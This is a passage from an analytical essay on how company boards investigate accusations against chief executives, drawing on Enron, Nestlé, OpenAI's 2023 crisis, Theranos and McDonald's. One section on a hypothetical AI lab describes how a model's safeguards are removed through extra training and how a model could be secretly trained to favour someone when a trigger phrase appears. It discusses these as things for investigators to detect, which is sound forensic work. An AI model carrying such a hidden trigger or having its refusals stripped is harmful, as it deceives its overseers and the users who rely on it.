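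Enron's board set up its own investigative committee on October 28, with accounting advisers and a different law firm, Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering. Powers and colleagues concluded that deals of this kind had inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters. They found the worst problems only by examining the transactions in detail and discussing them with accountants, steps Enron had ruled out in August. In their view, the first inquiry's scope and process had "largely predetermined" its result.

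Max Hendrick, one of the Vinson & Elkins partners, defended the inquiry at Lay and Skilling's trial. He testified that many of Watkins's concerns came from office gossip and the notes to Enron's financial reports, according to Graczyk's *Outside law firm probed complaints*. His point has some merit, since Powers and colleagues agreed that she had some facts wrong. But anonymous reporters often know only part of the story, and directors hire investigators to find the rest.

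The second committee had weaknesses too. One of its three members, Herbert Winokur, had been on the board when it approved the deals. So only the other two judged the board's conduct, according to a footnote in the copy of the committee's report that Baird and Picker reprinted. The committee also had no power to compel outsiders to talk, and Fastow refused to answer most of its questions.

### Evidence, leave and interviews

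Once the scope is settled, investigators should copy the important records before the chief executive learns of the inquiry. A specialist can copy company mailboxes and laptops without their users noticing, and switch off automatic deletion. The lawyers can then send staff a "legal hold", a notice to keep everything relevant, which will also alert them that something is wrong. A chief executive with a day's warning could delete messages or move conversations to a personal phone, which the company usually has no right to seize. Copies of deleted messages may survive on the company's servers, as McDonald's discovered about eight months after dismissing its chief executive.

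Enron was careless about this as well. Watkins testified that when Fastow learned she had written the letter, he wanted to fire her and seize her computer. The head of human resources gave her a new laptop, let her delete whatever she liked from the old one, and then gave the old one to Fastow. This was meant kindly, but nobody seems to have made a full copy before she deleted files, some of which might have been evidence. Hendrick testified that his firm's inquiry had found no sign that Enron tried to retaliate against her.

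The committee must also decide whether the chief executive should keep working during the investigation. Paid leave removes the accused's day-to-day authority over witnesses and records, but it also makes them look guilty, and an innocent chief executive may never fully recover from that. A listed company would normally have to tell investors within four business days that someone else had taken over. The committee could instead let the chief executive keep working but cut off access to the relevant systems and forbid any discussion of the case with staff. That would be reasonable for a suspicious expense claim. In the engineer's case, the accused may control a copy of a powerful model with no safeguards. The committee should at least secure that copy on the first day, and leave seems justified once the records confirm that the copy exists.

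Lawyers usually interview junior witnesses first and the accused last, once they have documents to ask about. They begin each interview with an "Upjohn warning", named after a 1981 Supreme Court case. They explain that they represent the company and not the employee, that the conversation is privileged, and that the company alone can decide to disclose it, even to prosecutors. They may ask the employee to keep the interview confidential, but they can't stop anyone from going to a regulator. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign statements that threatened them with discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval.

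A chief executive can influence these interviews without attending them. A friendly message to an old colleague the night before may be enough, or witnesses may simply know that the chief executive will probably still be in charge next year. The list of witnesses can also expose the reporter. If the lawyers interview only the six people who can open the record of the order, the chief executive will suspect those six. The lawyers should interview several dozen people, ask everyone the same opening questions, and never ask who wrote the report. As a witness, the engineer could then describe the record without admitting that she had reported it.

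### Nestlé's two inquiries

Nestlé, the Swiss food company, investigated its chief executive twice in 2025 and reached opposite conclusions. In May, employees used its Speak Up hotline to allege that Laurent Freixe was in a relationship with a direct subordinate and had favoured her. An outside vendor runs the hotline, but Nestlé's own compliance officers assess the reports. If a report meets one of 11 criteria, such as involving a member of the executive board, they can pass it to the compliance team at headquarters, according to Swissinfo's *Whistleblowing platform led to dismissal of Nestlé CEO*. A complaint about Freixe could therefore reach people who ultimately worked for him. Nestlé told Swissinfo that the board acted immediately on receiving the information.

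| | First inquiry | Second inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to early summer | About the start of August to September 1 |
| Prompted by | Hotline reports in May | Further reports, with somewhat different details |
| Investigators | Internal | Outside counsel from the law firm Bär & Karrer |
| Overseen by | The board | Paul Bulcke, the chairman, and Pablo Isla, the lead independent director |
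| Freixe's response | Denial | Denial |
| Result | Allegation unsubstantiated | Relationship confirmed; Freixe dismissed |

Bloomberg's *Nestlé Chairman Faces Career-Defining Test on Cusp of Retirement* is the source for the dates and for who was in charge. A letter also reached Bulcke. Bloomberg places it at the start of the affair, but Fox Business' *How the Nestle CEO's inappropriate relationship with a subordinate was uncovered*, relying on The Wall Street Journal, lists it among the things that moved the case forward after the first tip.

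The first inquiry seems to have given Freixe's word considerable weight. He denied everything when investigators confronted him, and the board concluded that the rumours were unsubstantiated, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times for *The meltdown at Nestlé*. Goswami (2025), in *Nestlé’s CFO acknowledges board waited to launch deeper CEO probe*, called that inquiry "apparently cursory". Current and former executives told the Financial Times that the relationship was an "open secret" in management. If so, investigators who questioned enough of Freixe's colleagues in May had a decent chance of hearing about it, although some colleagues might not have talked to an investigator on the company's staff.

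The outside lawyers may have reached a different result partly because they had more information to work with. Anna Manz, Nestlé's finance chief, called the second inquiry "broader" and said the later complaints contained slightly different information (Food Processing's *Multiple Complaints and Multiple Investigations Led to Nestle CEO Firing* (2025)). Bär & Karrer might also have failed if it had started in May with only the first tips. Nestlé hasn't published the evidence that settled the matter, so outsiders can't tell how much the lawyers' independence contributed. Still, the case suggests that directors should treat "unsubstantiated" as a provisional result, and that employees who keep reporting after a failed inquiry can be right.

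Freixe remained chief executive throughout. He told Bloomberg that the company seized his phone without notice on the day it dismissed him, more than three months after the first complaints. Unless someone had already copied its contents, he could have deleted messages during those months, though there is no public evidence that he did.

Bulcke was an awkward choice to help oversee the second inquiry because he had overseen Freixe's selection and publicly called him the "perfect fit". Isla could have overseen the inquiry without him. Nestlé denied that Bulcke had tried to shield Freixe, and the inquiry did end in Freixe's dismissal. But investors questioned Bulcke's handling of it, and he agreed to leave early, with Isla replacing him on October 1 (Bloomberg's *Nestlé Chairman Bulcke to Step Down Early After CEO’s Ouster* (2025)).

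Freixe has since challenged his dismissal and is seeking part of his 2025 bonus and his unvested shares (Eastlake, 2026, *Former Nestlé CEO in legal dispute with Swiss food giant following sacking*). His lawyer said that Nestlé had removed him "without a hearing", according to EFA News. Freixe had chances to deny the allegation, but that isn't the same as seeing the evidence and answering it. A board that gives the accused the main documents and a few days to respond will make fewer mistakes, and its decision will be easier to defend in court.

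### Who can read the findings

Law firms often prefer to deliver their findings orally. Directors can question the lawyers on the spot, and the company avoids creating a document that its opponents might obtain. But each director may remember the briefing differently, and a chief executive's allies can later describe it however suits them. Lawyers writing a report have to connect each conclusion to evidence, and later readers can notice gaps, as they can in Vinson & Elkins's letter.

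Attorney-client privilege can protect an investigation's findings whether lawyers deliver them in writing or orally, and a related rule protects material that lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a court can still make the company produce the server logs or the chief executive's order, even if it can't see the lawyers' analysis of them. A company can lose the protection by sharing the findings, even orally. In 2017 a federal court in Florida ruled that a law firm had given up protection for certain interview notes by summarising them orally to the SEC.

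Several groups might eventually get hold of the findings:

- **Stockholders** can sometimes obtain privileged documents if they show good cause. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order for Walmart to hand over some about its response to bribery allegations in Mexico. Delaware's 2025 limits on requests for company records have probably made this harder.
- **Regulators** can demand the facts, and companies often volunteer the rest in the hope of lighter treatment.
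- **A dismissed chief executive** who sues may get part of the file, particularly if the company defends itself by relying on the investigation.
- **The reporter** generally has no right to the findings, only to SB 53's monthly updates if she is a covered employee who used the anonymous channel.

The most worrying person who could read the interview notes is a chief executive who survives the investigation. In 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled that control of a company's attorney-client privilege passes to its new management. If the chief executive's supporters replace the directors, the new board could claim the right to read the notes, including notes of interviews with employees who gave evidence against the chief executive. The old committee's lawyers could argue that the notes belong to the committee alone, but that argument might fail. Investigators can reduce the risk by leaving names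 out of their notes where the facts don't depend on them, and by keeping the key to any code names outside the company.

The committee's last decision is what to publish. To get a bland statement, a chief executive may offer to leave quietly or threaten to sue. Nestlé (2025) announced that Freixe's dismissal followed an investigation into an undisclosed relationship with a direct subordinate, but the published findings don't cover the alleged favouritism. Enron's committee produced a detailed public report, although the company was already bankrupt and had little reputation left to protect. OpenAI published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's review of its 2023 crisis. Even a short summary should state who chose the investigators, what they could not examine, and which allegations they couldn't resolve, all of which a company can disclose without identifying any witness.

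### What an AI lab would need besides lawyers

A law firm could establish who signed the order for the engineer's chief executive, but it would need technical help to find out what the copy was and what anyone had done with it.

The committee's expert would begin with the logs of who opened, copied or moved the model's weights. If the lab rents servers from a cloud company, that company also keeps some records, which the chief executive can't edit. The expert could also check network traffic for a burst large enough to be the transfer. One terabyte of weights, for example, would take about 13 minutes to send at ten gigabits a second, which should be visible. But companies routinely delete such records to save space. If a lab kept them for 90 days and its inquiry began as late as Nestlé's second one, most of the records from before the first complaint would be gone. The legal hold therefore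 has to cover machine logs as well as email.

The two colleagues switched off the logs on the copy, so investigators may never learn what anyone asked it. Investigators could still learn how much it ran, because a large model needs expensive chips and labs track which jobs use them. Two hundred hours of use spread over six weekends would be much harder to explain than an hour on one afternoon, which would fit a quick test.

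Training records should show how the safeguards were removed. Making a model stop refusing dangerous requests usually takes extra training, which leaves behind data, code and intermediate versions of the model. The expert can check whether the copy's weights were altered by comparing their fingerprint with the original's. If the fingerprints differ, the expert still has to find out what changed, for instance by giving both versions the same dangerous requests on an isolated machine and counting the refusals.

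Testing would be less useful for investigating a subtler accusation, such as that the chief executive had the company's main model secretly trained to favour them. The model might do so only when a request contains a particular phrase, and testers who didn't know the phrase could try thousands of requests without seeing anything odd. Investigators would do better to study the training data and the record of who changed it.

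Suitable investigators are hard to find. Everybody at the lab ultimately answers to the accused. Computer-forensics firms understand servers but may never have examined how a lab trains a model, and many of the outsiders who understand training work for rivals or depend on the lab for access to its models. The committee will probably need a team of outsiders and employees. An outside expert could decide what to look for, while two engineers from different parts of the company retrieve the records and check each other's work. None of them should search the evidence with the lab's ordinary AI tools, because colleagues might be able to see the queries, and someone with enough access could alter the answers.

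The engineers who help would also need protection. The committee could take over decisions about their pay and dismissal during the investigation, but the chief executive may still be there when it ends. Temporary protection wouldn't reassure an engineer whose shares vest over the next three years, so the committee should require an independent director's consent to dismiss any of these engineers until their shares have vested.

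## OpenAI's board and its chief executive, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, and a law firm investigated only after he had returned. No other frontier lab's board has publicly acted on accusations from senior staff against its chief executive. The accusers gave the directors their names, and one accuser was himself a director, so the directors did not face the difficulties of an anonymous message like the engineer's.

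On paper, the directors had almost unchecked power. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. Its directors elected their own successors, and neither investors nor employees could vote them out. Altman controlled no votes beyond his own. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly said he has no direct stake in the company. He sat on the board with two other executives, president Greg Brockman, who chaired it, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

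### What the directors had missed

Toner gave her fullest account in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 "on Twitter". She said Altman always had a harmless-sounding explanation when the directors raised concerns, which was partly why they took so long to act.

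Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, supports Toner's account of the ChatGPT release. She testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him, and Musk was suing Altman. But nobody seems to dispute that the board wasn't told. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied to Toner in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a decent explanation of why Altman might not have sought the board's approval, but it doesn't explain why nobody notified the directors.

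Toner also said that Altman hadn't told the other directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI has said that he had no financial interest in the fund either, and that his ownership was a temporary arrangement, which it ended in 2024. The directors still needed to know about it to judge whether he had a conflict of interest.

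Her most serious complaint was that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked. In 2025, Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal described something he had left out. After a long board meeting, an employee stopped a director and asked about a test of GPT-4 in India, which Microsoft had run without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Altman hadn't mentioned the test in the meeting, so the director learned of it through this chance conversation, which is a poor substitute for a reporting channel.

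### Sutskever's memo

These gaps had made the directors uneasy, and complaints from senior staff then led them to plan Altman's dismissal. Much of the evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the charitable mission that Musk had funded, and which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Toner testified there that a starting point for the dismissal was Sutskever coming to her with concerns, and that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight rather than any single thing, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026).

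Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. In his deposition on October 1, 2025, excerpted in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam." Removal began to look feasible after Zilis and two other directors left during 2023. The directors therefore received his accusations late. A better hotline would not have made him report sooner, because he could already have telephoned any of them but thought the earlier board wouldn't act.

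After some discussions, one of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo, which opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, as a disappearing email, because he was worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a memo criticising Brockman. Sutskever told Musk's lawyer that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action.

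Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. OpenAI's lawyer took Sutskever through the memo's claims and asked how he knew each of them:

| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | What he did to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati | Did not speak to Kwon |
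| Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap | Did not speak to Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Did not ask Brockman |
| Altman told Sutskever and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience | Knew it first-hand |

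Sutskever said, when asked, that it "didn't occur to me" to speak to the people the memo named. He had fully believed Murati. The memo suggested that the directors talk to two other researchers, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he didn't know whether anyone had. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters, and that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". At least one of the claims, about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, was doubtful. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, said in 2024 that the firm hadn't fired Altman but had asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI.

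Although the document ran to 52 pages, most of its examples came from Murati, so they did little to corroborate each other. The screenshots were better evidence than her opinions because they showed what people had written, but whoever collects screenshots also chooses what to leave out.

The directors had other sources besides the memo. Murati told staff in March 2024 that individual directors had asked her for feedback about Altman, that she had given it, and that Altman already knew all of it. Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, cites a report by Karen Hao of The Atlantic that Murati said in 2023 she wasn't "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (AI that can do most of what people can). The directors could also compare what they heard from her and Sutskever with their own experience of being left uninformed. McCauley testified that they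 had "buckets of concerns" about repeated crises and doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

Three directors received the details of the accusations before Altman knew that anyone was discussing him, and they believed the accusations. But they could have had better means of judging them for themselves. They hired no investigators to collect documents, and they didn't hear Altman's side. They had enough evidence to decide that they no longer trusted him, but much less that could persuade anybody else.

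### Five days in November

At noon on Friday, November 17, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board was dismissing him. The directors made Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board but asked him to stay at the company, and he resigned that evening. In their public statement, the directors said Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board, which hindered its work, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald article *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. They gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, much of it as computing power, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

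The directors may have had honourable reasons for saying so little. A detailed account would have pointed to Murati, since so many of the screenshots were hers, and might have prompted Altman to sue. But other people gave their own accounts. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

The directors had put Murati, their main witness, in charge of the company without making sure that she supported the dismissal. She pressed them for a fuller justification. According to Khaleej Times, she testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and was sometimes deceptive, but that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and feared the company would fall apart. Fortune (2026) described a text exchange from those days in which Altman asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she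 replied, "Sam this is very bad."

In a meeting with the directors, the executive team argued that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that it would be consistent. Her reply is defensible as a reading of the charter, because a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe for humanity might in some circumstances do more good by closing, but it was a very poor way to calm several hundred anxious employees. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme cases in which he would agree with her, but that this wasn't one of them.

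Over the weekend the directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, especially Toner. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

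On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later denied having demanded Altman's return and said Microsoft was trying to steady OpenAI, but he confirmed that Microsoft had made contingency plans to employ Altman and other OpenAI staff (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Employees therefore had somewhere to go, and more than 700 of about 770 signed a petition threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. The directors had 52 pages of written evidence for their allegations, but the signatories complained that the board had never provided any, despite many requests.

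Murati and Sutskever both signed the petition, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. The employees had money at stake as well as loyalties. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reported that Sutskever held vested shares worth about $4 billion. He testified that he wasn't worried about losing them. At the trial, he called the attempt to remove Altman a "Hail Mary".

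Late on Tuesday, November 21, the directors agreed to Altman's return. In return, Altman and Brockman stayed off the board for the time being, D'Angelo kept his seat, and the new board agreed to commission an independent review. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. In his message to staff, which OpenAI published, Altman wrote that he had "zero ill will" toward Sutskever and hoped to keep working with him. Sutskever left the company the following May, and Murati left that autumn.

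### The WilmerHale review

The new board started with three members: Summers, D'Angelo and Taylor, who chaired it. Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the review. D'Angelo was left off because he had voted for the dismissal. Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale on December 8. Sutskever had more reason than most to be suspicious, but he testified that he knew of nothing to make him doubt their independence.

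The new directors were still in an awkward position, because they had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back. If the review had convinced them that he should go, they would have had to dismiss him in front of the same staff and investors who had just shown how they would react to his dismissal. Altman also stayed in charge of the company while the lawyers interviewed his employees. In his message to staff, he wrote that he looked forward to working closely with the new directors on several "crucial steps", including the review. This was probably just politeness, but an executive waiting to be interviewed could have taken it as a sign of how the review would end.

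WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, their advisers and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On March 8, 2024, OpenAI published a summary of about 400 words. According to the summary, the firm found:

- a breakdown of trust between Altman and the earlier board had led to the dismissal, and the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons;
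- worries about unsafe or insecure products, the speed of development, the company's finances or what it had told investors, customers and partners had not caused the dismissal;
- the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting Altman respond;
- they had expected the dismissal to ease problems in management and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company;
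- they had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The same day, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, returned Altman to the board and elected three more directors. It also announced an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors. Sutskever had no such hotline when he resorted to a disappearing email.

Press coverage concentrated on the old board's mistakes. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) led with the findings that the directors hadn't realised how much damage they would do and hadn't given Altman a chance to respond. Those criticisms are fair, but the published summary of WilmerHale's review leaves open the main question of whether Altman had misled the board. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors believed he had and that this was their real reason for removing him. It may also have concluded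 that they were right or that they were wrong, since the published text is consistent with either.

"Did not mandate removal" is also a strange standard, because very little short of a serious crime obliges a board to dismiss its chief executive. A more useful standard is whether a reasonable board could have dismissed him, and the finding about broad discretion suggests that it could.

OpenAI has never published the full findings. The summary mentions several briefings for the committee but no written report. It identifies who commissioned the review, but not which allegations the lawyers examined, which they resolved or what they could not check.

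Later testimony shows how much this left out. WilmerHale interviewed Sutskever, so its lawyers could have asked him everything that OpenAI's lawyer asked in 2025, including how little of the memo he had verified. Sutskever said he was too far removed from the process to judge the review's integrity. Murati testified that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. WilmerHale could have checked this by asking the company's lawyers whether they had cleared the model.

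The testimony also complicates the finding about safety. If Murati is right, at least one of the alleged lies was about whether a model needed a safety review. The directors might have objected to the lie without thinking the model dangerous. If so, the finding is accurate but easy to misread. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk paid $1,500 an hour as an expert witness, was asked to assume that Altman had falsely claimed the model didn't need a review and had released it without one. He said a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

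### Altman's account and the later board's

Altman denies deliberately deceiving anyone. He told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the Board", and said he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He agreed that trust had broken down and described "a big difference of opinion" with the directors. In March 2024 he had apologised for a dispute with a former director, which he said he could have handled "with more grace and care".

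That dispute was probably about a paper Toner co-wrote in October 2023, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Toner says that Altman responded by lying to other directors to get her off the board. Altman had grounds to be annoyed. Even Sutskever, who was not his ally by then, thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point supported asking her to leave the board.

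Much of the evidence fits Altman's version. A chief executive who dislikes conflict may tell two colleagues what each wants to hear and think of it as diplomacy, but when the two compare what they heard, they will call it lying. Sutskever's first-hand example, in which he and another researcher were told conflicting plans, could be a case of this. The claim about the lawyers is harder to explain this way because it concerned a simple fact, though Altman could have misunderstood what a lawyer told him.

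Most of the witnesses against Altman had something to gain. Murati and Sutskever each run a rival AI company, and Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had cost them their board seats. But Sutskever also had a financial interest in OpenAI's success, with a remaining stake he estimated at about $7 billion. Five former colleagues, including Zilis, still gave broadly similar accounts under oath, even though they didn't all want the same thing; Murati, for example, had opposed the dismissal.

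On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, so the trial did not decide who was right. Musk said he would appeal.

The directors who took over have consistently supported Altman. In their Economist article, Taylor and Summers wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found him highly forthcoming. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined the board in August 2024, testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. Their view deserves weight because they saw far more of the company than any outsider, but it is better evidence about Altman's conduct after 2023 than before. A chief executive who has just lost his job over a lack of candour has good reason to keep the next board well informed. If the dismissal did make Altman more forthcoming,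 it achieved part of its purpose. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified, however, that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced.

### Why the dismissal didn't last

The evidence was probably good enough for the decision the directors had to make, even though the memo relied heavily on one person and some of its claims were gossip. The directors didn't have to prove fraud to a court, and a board that can't believe its chief executive can't do its job. They had two senior executives' accounts and their own experience to go on. Murati later repeated the central charges under oath. Better evidence would mainly have helped the directors persuade other people, but they showed those people almost none of the evidence they had.

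The process was poor. Sutskever called it "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience, and WilmerHale reached much the same conclusion. Toner's defence is that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had suspected anything, so the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers. They had another reason to hurry, because only four of the six directors wanted Altman out, and the board would have split three to three if he had replaced Toner with somebody friendlier.

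This justifies keeping the plan from Altman until the last moment, but it doesn't justify most of the other omissions. Before Friday's call, the directors could have written a two-page account of specific incidents and agreed with Murati what it would reveal about her. They could have asked her whether she would back the decision in public, and chosen a different interim chief executive if she wouldn't. They could have had a law firm ready to start investigating on Monday and put Altman on leave until it finished, which would have given the staff a result to wait for. They could have given Nadella an hour's notice. All this would have taken perhaps another week of secret work and added some risk of a leak.

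It might still have failed, because the directors controlled neither the staff nor the money. Even if a full explanation had kept half of the petition's signatories from signing, nearly half the company would still have been threatening to quit, with jobs waiting at the firm that supplied its computers. Putting Altman on leave would also have delayed the share sale for months. Some employees would have preferred an honest chief executive to an early payout, but many had worked happily under Altman and knew nothing of the board's concerns. They also barely knew the directors. Sutskever hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

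The lack of power over staff and capital therefore seems the most important cause, and the poor process made it much worse. Even after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were a majority of the four remaining directors, and no one could remove them. They could legally have held out and kept full control of the organisation, but most of its employees were about to leave.

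## Boards outside AI that ignored or acted on accusations

Boards in other industries have dealt with accusations against chief executives for much longer than AI company boards have. Enough later became public to trace what the directors did at the blood-testing company Theranos, McDonald's, the oil company BP and the broadcaster CBS. The accounts aren't neutral, since McDonald's and BP published their own versions and much of the Theranos story comes from a reporter's interviews with former insiders.

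### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to test a few drops of blood from a finger. In late 2006, the finance chief, Henry Mosley, learned that the company's demonstrations for investors ended with a previously recorded result because the device often failed. He told Holmes that "we've been fooling investors" and she fired him immediately, according to Carreyrou's *What Happened When Theranos Exec Confronted Elizabeth Holmes* (2018).

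A year later a director, Avie Tevanian, asked to see the contracts behind the company's revenue forecasts, and Holmes said they were under legal review. He also opposed a share grant that he thought would give her more votes. The chairman, Donald Lucas, then told Tevanian that Holmes felt he was asking too many questions, and suggested that he resign. Tevanian agreed, according to *Theranos*, a business school case study (Neto, 2020).

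In 2008, a few months after Tevanian left, general counsel Michael Esquivel and head of sales Todd Surdey warned the board that Holmes had exaggerated the forecasts. This was about as strong as a staff accusation gets, because two senior people from different departments gave their names, one of them was the company's lawyer, and they brought evidence. Four directors agreed to replace Holmes with Tom Brodeen, one of the four, until they found a permanent chief executive.

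According to John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood*, the Theranos board called Elizabeth Holmes in to tell her it had decided to remove her as chief executive. Over the next two hours she admitted that there were problems with her management, promised to be more open, and persuaded the board to let her stay. Tom Brodeen, a director, stayed neutral because he had little wish to come out of retirement to run a start-up in a field he didn't know.

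Holmes afterwards fired Esquivel. Giving a young founder a second chance was defensible in 2008, when the public couldn't yet buy a Theranos test, but letting her fire an accuser was much harder to defend. The directors could have prevented the firing by requiring her to get their consent. Instead, they lost the person best placed to tell them whether she was keeping her promise to be open with them. A better hotline would not have helped, because the directors had already heard the accusation and believed it.

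Holmes later assigned her own shares 100 votes each, which gave her 99 percent of all votes, according to Waikar (2018). The next insider to reach a director was Tyler Shultz, a young research engineer whose grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, had joined the board. He first emailed Holmes about inaccurate tests. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, answered that the only further email he wanted on the subject was an apology.

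Shultz resigned and went to his grandfather, who believed Holmes and told him that the devices were already in use in medevac helicopters and operating rooms. Holmes said under oath in 2017 that they had never been used in either, according to Dunn, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes says 'I don't know' 600-plus times*. A director could have found this out years earlier by asking to see the devices in use in a helicopter.

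Shultz took his story to Carreyrou, whose first article appeared in October 2015, about seven years after the board's reversal. By then investors had put more than $700 million into Theranos. The company then voided tens of thousands of test results and dissolved in 2018, and a court later sentenced Holmes to more than 11 years in prison for fraud.

### McDonald's

On October 16, 2019, McDonald's learned of an allegation that its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, had been in a relationship with an employee. The independent directors met immediately and hired outside lawyers. Ten days later they had a detailed report and had decided to dismiss him. They approved the terms on November 1.

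The case moved quickly partly because the lawyers searched so little. The employee described a consensual relationship of a few weeks, conducted by text and video call, and Easterbrook confirmed her account. He denied having a sexual relationship with any other employee. The lawyers checked the pictures, videos and text messages on his work phone and found nothing to contradict him, according to the complaint attached to McDonald's *Form 8-K* (2020).

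The directors then let him go "without cause", which entitled him to more than $40 million in severance. To withhold it, the company would have had to prove dishonesty, fraud, illegality or moral turpitude, and the directors doubted that one consensual relationship would qualify.

In July 2020 an anonymous report alleged a relationship between Easterbrook and a second employee. This time the investigators searched his email account on the company's servers and found dozens of nude or explicit photographs and videos that he had sent from his work address to his personal one. He had deleted the emails from his phone without realising that the server kept copies. The images and their time stamps showed that he had had physical relationships with three employees in the year before his dismissal. He had also approved a share grant worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to one of them, within days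 of their second encounter.

McDonald's sued Easterbrook that August. He answered that the company already had this information on its own systems when it negotiated his severance, according to Insurance Journal's *McDonald's Settles With Ex-CEO Easterbrook Over Claim He Lied About Sexual Affairs* (2021). That is a fair criticism of the first inquiry, though it doesn't excuse the lie. The emails were on those systems in October 2019, and the lawyers could have copied the mailbox in an afternoon. In December 2021 he settled, apologising and returning shares and cash then worth over $105 million (McDonald's, 2021).

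Regulators and courts were fairly lenient with McDonald's. The SEC (2023) fined Easterbrook $400,000 and barred him from serving as an officer or director for five years. It faulted McDonald's for not telling investors that treating his dismissal as "without cause" had been a choice, but did not fine the company. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed stockholders' claims against the directors and called their severance decision "a classic business judgment", according to Paul, Weiss.

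Spector, Bell and Gartland (2020), in *McDonald's Clawback Suit Against Former CEO*, advise boards to investigate thoroughly and to consider hiring outside lawyers. The case supports the advice to be thorough better than the advice about outside lawyers, because outside lawyers ran the narrow inquiry and an internal investigation found the photographs. But by 2020 the former chief executive could no longer fire the staff investigating him, so their success is poor evidence that in-house staff could have done the same while he was in charge.

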